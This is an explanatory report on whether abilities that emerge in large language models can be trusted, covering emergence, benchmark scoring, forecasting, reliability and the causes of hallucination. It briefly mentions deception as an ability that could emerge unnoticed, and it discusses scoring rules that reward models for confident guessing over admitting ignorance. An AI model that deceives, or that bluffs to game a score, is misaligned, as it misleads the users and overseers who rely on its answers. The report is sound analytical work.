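# Can abilities that appear only in large language models be trusted in real-world use?

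## What does it mean for an ability to emerge, and what does trusting it require?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people have been surprised that such a narrow task produces grammar, working computer code and factual recall. Some abilities are missing from small models and appear only in much larger ones. Engineers didn't design these abilities individually, so no specification lists what they are good for, and people have to measure them to find out. Measuring matters most in medicine, law and other uses where a wrong answer can seriously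 harm someone's health, liberty, money or safety.

### How developers build a language model

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units with connections of varying strength between them. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and the largest models have billions or trillions of them. They start out random and are adjusted by training on a huge body of text. At each position in the text, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training software calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),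 a survey by more than 100 independent experts, a training run covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Scale" means the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training.

The result is a base model, which only continues text. When given a question, it may answer or it may continue with four more questions, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on worked examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, they reward correct answers directly. A finished product adds more parts. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access, so test results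 for the model alone may not apply to the system.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. A model's reasoning effort is how much of this text it may produce, and it can change the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and justifies it fluently. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee. The report adds that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. An ability can therefore appear in a new version of a model that is no bigger than the old one.

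Researchers test a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. MMLU, for instance, contains 57 tests in subjects such as history, law and mathematics, and BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. A score means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options but practically nothing on three-digit addition, where well over a thousand answers are possible.

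### Two senses of "emergent"

The most widely used definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat near the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level. The smaller models' scores give no reason to expect the rise.

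Addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested models on questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?", where the answer had to be 1053. Krakauer and colleagues report that, on three-digit sums, a model with 6 billion parameters was correct about 1% of the time, one with 13 billion about 8%, and one with 175 billion about 80%. That is a striking rise, but the largest model still got about one sum in five wrong. An ability counts as emergent once performance rises above the low level seen in smaller models, even if it is still far from perfect.

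Where the flat stretch of low scores ends is partly a matter of interpretation. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3, while a Google blog post about the same research, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), puts 13 billion at the end of the flat stretch. The score at that scale, 8%, fits either description. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-line definition also leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly intend both. Researchers still dispute how much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes this dispute when it repeats the definition.

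The threshold is not a fixed property of the ability either, as Wei and colleagues themselves say. Better training data can lower it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 98.5% to 100% of three-digit additions right, at sizes where GPT-3 had scored next to nothing, though their test was easier because it left out sums that need carrying. The prompt matters too. The largest GPT-3 model got 76.9% of two-digit sums right with no solved example in the prompt, 99.6% with one example, and 100% with fifty. A claim that an ability emerges at a certain scale therefore applies only to a particular model family, training method and way of asking the question.

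In an older and much broader sense, from the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it belongs to the whole and is hard to foresee from the parts, as the behaviour of an ant colony is hard to foresee from single ants. CSET observes that everything a neural network learns is emergent in this sense, since programmers design only the network's simple structure and the learning procedure. A small model's grasp of English plurals would count, and so would a giant model's arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) finds a similar usage in the media, where the word covers whatever a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text. Krakauer and colleagues are stricter and would reserve the term for cases where the network has also formed new, compressed internal representations that account for the ability, which a jump on a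 benchmark is not enough to establish.

The two main senses of emergence raise different worries. Emergence with scale makes it hard to predict what the next model will do. Emergence in the broad sense means that even a familiar ability in an existing model has no design to inspect. An engineer who doubts a bridge can recalculate the load from the drawings, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a language model's ability has to judge mainly by how the model behaves in tests. This is true whether the ability grew gradually or appeared suddenly.

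### What "knowledge" and "trust" mean here

"Knowledge" here means information that a model can recall and use. Whether a model also has beliefs is a separate question, and nothing below depends on it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned this behavioural idea into a test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to every question about each fact. The grade of a question q is the share of gradable answers that are correct:

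g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 for at least one prompt that reproduces the passage where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact only if g(q) exceeds 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it, which vary in phrasing and direction. For example, a model may say correctly that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when the question names the club and asks for the band. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 25% to 33% of them. A single right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will recall the same fact when the question is worded differently.

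According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard trust as a form of reliance that involves more than relying on someone. A person who trusts someone counts on their willingness as well as their competence, and can be betrayed. For software, only competence can be measured, so in this report trust in a model means reliance that the evidence justifies for a given use. The definition leaves out how confident users feel, since people can feel very confident with little evidence.

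Trusting an ability for a given use requires evidence about that use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a reported failure rate describes a model only under a stated and dated method of measurement, because results change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who scores them. A general claim that a model "is 92% accurate" therefore leaves out most of what a hospital or a law firm would need to know.

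Justified reliance depends on several questions, and each can have its own answer:

1. Is the ability real? The test has to measure what it claims to measure, and the model must not have met the questions in its training data.
2. Is the output true? Truthfulness is the degree to which what a model asserts is true, as opposed to merely plausible or popular. A plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact is a hallucination.
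3. Does confidence track accuracy? A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
4. Does success repeat? Reliability means correct results consistently, across repeated runs and small changes of wording or conditions.
5. Does it hold in the field, with real users and untidy inputs?
6. Can someone check the answer, and at what cost?

Truthfulness, calibration and reliability are easy to confuse. A model that repeats the same popular myth whenever asked is consistent but neither truthful nor reliable. A model that assigns 60% confidence to each of its answers and gets 60% of them right is well calibrated, even though the other 40% are false.

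Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long measured such properties separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply four of them to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The four are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, meaning a limit on the harm when something fails. The paper uses "reliability" for all four together, a broader sense than the one above, and argues that they are all independent of raw capability. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This suggests that a model won't necessarily become dependable at a task just by getting better at it.

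### One model, several answers

Whether an ability has emerged and whether it can be trusted are separate questions. Suppose a tenants' advice office wants a model to read letters from the housing court and work out the last day for an appeal. The staff write 200 new test letters, so that none can be in the training data, and run each one through the model five times. Of the 1,000 answers, 920 are right. A smaller model from the same developer gets almost none right. The ability looks real, and by Wei and colleagues' definition it may well be emergent.

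The other 80 answers give wrong dates in the same assured tone as the rest, and a tenant who acts on one may lose their home. The model reports 95% confidence in every answer and 92% are right, so its confidence nearly matches its average accuracy, which makes it fairly well calibrated. But because it reports the same 95% for right and wrong dates, the figure can't help anyone find the wrong ones. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and here the model has none. Its answers to the same letter can also vary between runs. All five runs are correct on 160 letters, but on the other 40 some runs are right and some are wrong, so whether those tenants get the right date depends on which run the office happened to make.

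Then the office tries the model on real letters. Tenants send phone photos of letters that are often creased and badly lit, and the share of correct dates falls to 70%. But every answer gives the date on the letter, the rule that applies and the count of days, and an adviser who has the letter can check these in about a minute.

On this evidence, the office could reasonably let the model draft dates for an adviser who checks every one, but not let it text dates straight to tenants. Although the model and the test results are the same in both cases, only in the first can someone correct a wrong date before it harms a tenant.

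### Transparent use

That judgement depended entirely on information the office had gathered itself. Most people who use a language model have no such information. Use of a model is transparent when users and overseers can see what the system was tested for, how often it fails and what a particular answer is based on. They don't need to understand the model's parameters. In the advice office, a tenant would know that a program drafted the date and an adviser checked it, and the adviser would be able to see the rule and the count behind it. The office's supervisor would have the 70% figure for photographed letters as well as the higher 92% figure, along with the version of the model that produced both. If the developer replaces that version, the figures are for a system the office no longer uses.

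Developers hold much of the information needed for transparent use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, although some developers are highly open. It accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information. When developers do withhold it, outside researchers find the models harder to study, and a buyer such as the advice office must either run its own tests or rely on the developer's word.

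## Are the sudden gains real, and can they be predicted?

If an ability improves smoothly with scale, a buyer who can't test every new model can predict its performance from a few tests of smaller or older ones. Those tests are nearly useless if the ability is absent in small models and then appears suddenly in larger ones. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which pattern abilities follow, and the answer seems to depend on the task and how it is scored.

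### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that other teams had published, from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They measured scale mainly by training computation, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). For most tasks they looked at few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's parameters don't change. The table shows the scale at which performance on some of the abilities they listed first rose clearly above guessing.

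| Task | Model family | Training computation (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |
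| Gains from chain of thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |

The last row concerns a technique, asking the model for intermediate steps. Wei's team also called a technique emergent if it helped only large models, and this one did not help the smaller versions of LaMDA.

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, even at 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included one solved example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of a different design. But PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later scored well above guessing when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about ten times the computation. GPT-3's flat results had misled its developers about what a larger model of the same basic design could do.

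However, the published results cover only a few model sizes, and these are far apart. In GPT-3's addition results, the next size up from 13 billion parameters was 175 billion. On a graph, a line between two such distant points can look like a sudden leap even if models of intermediate sizes would have shown gradual improvement.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

Wei and colleagues also noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, because it gives a point only if the whole answer is right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they checked the models' loss on the correct answer, which is the same −log p penalty used in training. Among small models, this loss was already falling as size increased, even though their scores were still at the level of guessing.

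Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this caveat into a full alternative explanation. They start from scaling laws, the observation that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. For a model with N parameters, they write the average loss per token as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Because loss is −log p, the probability of getting a single token right is

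p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer and the expected number of wrong tokens are

exact match ≈ p^L

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, these formulas give:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p^10) | Expected wrong tokens |
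|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the model makes two fewer errors per answer, but its exact-match score barely changes. The score rises by 55 points between the last two rows, even though errors per answer fall by less than one.

Small test sets make the contrast sharper. A model with a p = 0.50 chance of getting each token right gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right. On a test of 200 questions, it would score zero about four times in five, and a researcher would probably record the ability as absent.

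Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, even though the answer is a single letter. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. That probability can rise from 10% to 30% without raising the model's score, as long as some wrong option stays at 40%. An alternative measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so it changes with every such shift.

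The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer's team admits. Real mistakes tend to cluster. If p is 0.80 and all the errors fall in one fifth of the answers, exact match is 80% instead of 11%. The formula shows how a jump could arise, but the real curve for a given task may therefore be much less steep.

### Where the scoring explanation holds

Outsiders could query GPT-3, so the team tested the idea on it directly. They asked four versions, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, and scored the same outputs in two ways. The sudden jump appeared by exact match on answers of four or five digits. But the models improved steadily with size when scored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. When the team generated many more test questions, even the smallest model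 did better than chance by exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

For other model families, they reanalysed published BIG-Bench results. If the jumps came from the models, most reasonable ways of scoring a task should show them. But in a hand-compiled list of claimed emergent abilities, only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent ability, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Because the LaMDA family's outputs were available, they could also rescore its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

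They also produced sudden jumps on purpose in image models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained several families of small image networks that improved steadily with size, then scored them harshly. Networks that classify handwritten digits seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they earned a point only for getting a whole set of images right. Networks that compress and rebuild photographs did the same when the score counted only images rebuilt to within a fixed error. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes in an article on the work that vision researchers don't normally use such harsh metrics.

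These tests make a strong case on arithmetic, where answers are several tokens long and the smooth curve appears in the same outputs. They don't show that every jump has this cause. The article's subheading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable" goes well beyond the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open that language models can have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of those reported so far look like products of the analysis. They also warn that with more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families to combine, a few curves will look sudden by chance.

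### Thresholds that remain under smooth scoring

Better training data can make up for size, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted test scores against training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

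On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%.

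Du's team proposed a new definition on this basis, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This also accounts for the older observations about size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss follows

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability needs a loss below some threshold η, it needs a model with more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. A smooth fall in loss thus produces a definite minimum size.

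Accuracy on MMLU is an all-or-nothing score, so Du's team measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier. That seems to favour Schaeffer's side, but Du's team discounted it because small models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and small models started out worse than this and moved towards it.

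Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that the threshold persists on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, even when they scored by probability. So the choice of metric can't fully explain the threshold on some important benchmarks. Scores rise gradually after the threshold rather than leaping. The threshold is still hard to forecast, though, because the flat scores before it don't indicate where it will come.

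A loss of 2.2 in one developer's model isn't directly comparable to a loss of 2.2 in another's, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens. The figure also doesn't account for post-training, which Du and colleagues note can raise MMLU and GSM8K scores by itself.

### The part that chance plays

Most curves of this kind are based on a single training run at each model size. But a number called the seed determines the random starting parameters and the random order of the training text, so repeating a run with a different seed produces a different model.

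Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much results vary with the random seed used in training. At each of many sizes, they trained 200 small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result flipped abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen that flip and reported a sudden new ability, though with different seeds the results might have formed a nearly straight line.

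The two clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Each model either has the skill or lacks it, so the jump is real for that model. But the skill does not appear at a fixed size; larger models are more likely to have it.

To test the idea in a setting closer to real language models, the team used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. The larger model's copies all scored around 25% or above.

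A model that scores near 0% on a four-option test, far below chance, isn't producing a valid answer letter at all. Much of the split therefore concerned the answer format. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format also drives the sudden rise on MMLU in general. But Du and colleagues found no threshold in their models on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and they suspect that MMLU rises late because its questions are harder. If the format explanation is right, a sudden rise on a medical exam may show only that the model has learned to reply with a letter.

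Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with many saved snapshots from training, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very small for most of training, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. The timing of this jump varied by seed, and some of the smaller models never made it. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and at each of the two largest sizes, all ten models did so.

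The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. A model has many attention "heads", each with its own pattern. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly just before the jump. Just after it, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the researchers copied only the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the earlier snapshot, the snapshot gained most of the missing performance.

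This is stronger evidence than a curve because it identifies what changed and shows that the change was enough to produce the ability. The scoring can't explain the sudden gain either, since the probability of a single token is a smooth measure. But the models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are elementary, so it is unknown whether a new skill in law or medicine develops the same way.

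### Forecasting what a new model will do

Forecasts work best once models have begun to succeed at a task. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which predicted this kind of performance from models that used a thousandth of the computation. They address the harder problem of forecasting success when every existing model still does no better than chance.

Their method relies on fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of one task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the more examples the researchers use, the weaker the model can be. They describe a model's score as

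score = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The team fits the formula's constants k, α and C to many fine-tuning runs on small models. It then reduces D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and the formula gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should acquire the ability.

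They fitted the method on snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. When they withheld the more advanced snapshots, the method could predict ahead to models trained with about four times the computation on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test. PaLM's rise on Word in Context came over a tenfold increase in computation, so even a method that could predict four times ahead would have given a late warning.

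The team also tried APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the series had no larger model.

Even the easier kind of forecast often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, fell with scale or rose suddenly.

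Predictability also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. In one comparison, changing the text on which the researchers measured loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. This evidence comes from two projects, and better methods may make predictions more reliable. But a developer who reports that abilities "scale predictably" should be able to say for which tasks and in which setup.

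Work from 2026 has improved the forecasts but has not removed the difficulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the standard logistic curve, and the network also worked on model families it had not been trained on. The low average is reassuring for planning, but less so for someone worried about one particular task, because it can hide a few large misses.

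Predicting which training data will produce the better model is easier than predicting the model's score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a testbed called DataDecide, in which researchers trained small models on 25 different text collections to find out which would be best for a large one. With smooth, probability-based scores, results on MMLU and several other benchmarks were over 80% predictable from experiments that used 0.01% of the computation needed for the large model. A developer can therefore choose between two text collections with fairly little computation and still not know what the resulting model will be able to do.

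Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest accuracy that models can reach with a given amount of training computation. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, drew the upper boundary from older generations, and checked whether newer models stayed under it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising as newer models reached higher accuracy with the same computation, so a forecast from the older models would have been too low. Mathematical reasoning is the kind of ability where developers can reward correct answers directly in post-training.

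### What this means for people who rely on a model

Users who need the whole answer right experience the jump in the exact-match column, even if the model's error rate per token has been falling smoothly all along. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a tool goes from being right about one time in three to nine times in ten. A pharmacist, for example, can't use a dose with one wrong digit. Snell and colleagues likewise point out that the measure that matters for practical and policy decisions is often all-or-nothing.

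By the same arithmetic, a model must keep improving after the jump to become reliable. For 99% of ten-token answers to be perfect, p must be about 0.999, or one error in a thousand tokens. For hundred-token answers, it must be about 0.9999. The smooth curve is the better guide for a translator who corrects a rough draft anyway, because each error avoided saves some work. The metric should therefore suit the job. A developer's chart of steady progress may be accurate but unsuitable for a pharmacist, who needs the whole answer to be correct.

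Tests on a small model also can't show that a larger one is reliable. An organisation might run its pilot on a cheap version and then buy the biggest model in the same family, assuming it will do everything the small one did, only better. On more than half of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, there was no dependable trend to support this. The larger model may also do things that never came up in the pilot, because the small version couldn't do them. Retraining at the same size may change abilities too, if the results on seeds carry over to commercial models. Nobody knows how far they do, because training a commercial model hundreds of times would cost too much.

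The hardest abilities to predict are those nobody is looking for. Every forecasting method above starts with a named task. Snell and colleagues' method needs examples to fine-tune on, and the others need benchmark scores to extrapolate. But, as Wei and colleagues point out, we probably don't know everything a model can do when prompted. Snell and colleagues list deception and writing malicious software among the abilities that could arrive this way. Without a test for such an ability, a developer can release a model that has it, and its users may be the first to find out.

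## Why do large models still state falsehoods?

A model that can explain an unfamiliar acronym is also fluent enough to invent an explanation. In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB actually stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none of the models answered "I don't know".

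In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict text produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing over "I don't know". Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI.

### Why prediction alone produces errors

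The theory starts with the task of judging whether a given text is valid, which is simpler than writing one. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text is entirely valid. A base model writes each text x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

Now set the model a test. Half the items are valid texts, drawn as in training, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model can take this test without extra training, because its own probabilities supply the verdicts: count x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

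err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. Suppose a false text is judged valid based on the probability the model gives it. Half the test is divided equally among the |E| errors, so this text makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model writes the text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

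The other kind of wrong verdict rejects a valid text because its probability is too low. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold, and p(B) their share of the training text. Half the test items are valid, so these wrong verdicts make up p(B)/2 of all verdicts. The model assigns B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because B contains at most |V| of them and each has probability 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors, and p(B) is twice the rate of these wrong verdicts.

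The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a person's birthday. Of the 365 sentences that each give a possible date, one is true and 364 are false. A model that has never seen the date gives each sentence a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects all of them, including the true one, so err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

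The argument depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes it small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, so the model would not yet be at a minimum. Post-training can worsen calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning.

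A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text gives the birthday and the model never does, δ is 1 and the lower bound on the model's error rate falls below zero. The result therefore applies to models that imitate their training text well, as base models do.

### Facts that appear only once

Models make more errors when valid text is harder to distinguish from errors. Spelling follows patterns, so large models rarely misspell. Other mistakes occur because a model represents the problem badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text as tokens, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. More reasoning can correct a miscount like this, but it can't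 supply a fact the model has never seen, such as a person's birthday.

The theory predicts a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So about one question in five will concern a person whose birthday the model never saw, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may still get those particular birthdays right.

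The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of one-off facts among N training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third takes off another half point if N is a billion, but almost 12 points if N is a million, which would leave a guaranteed error rate of about 8% instead of 20%. The round figure is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. It also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about celebrities will see fewer errors.

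Kalai's team reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. But this link doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing publications, since real ones are usually listed in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues conjecture that the fault there may lie in how neural networks store titles, which they do less dependably than a database.

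### Why post-training leaves the problem in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

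Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what such scoring hides. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors free | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

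A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many false statements.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges that a scoreboard doesn't change a model by itself. Kalai's team claims that developers choose models, data and methods that score well. That is plausible, but the team inferred it from the incentives and didn't compare models developed under different scoreboards. The incentive to guess also acts more directly, during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that developers who reward correct answers in mathematics or programming commonly give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

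### How a penalty changes the decision

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer with probability c of being right then earns c − L(1 − c) on average. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, an examiner should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
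|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
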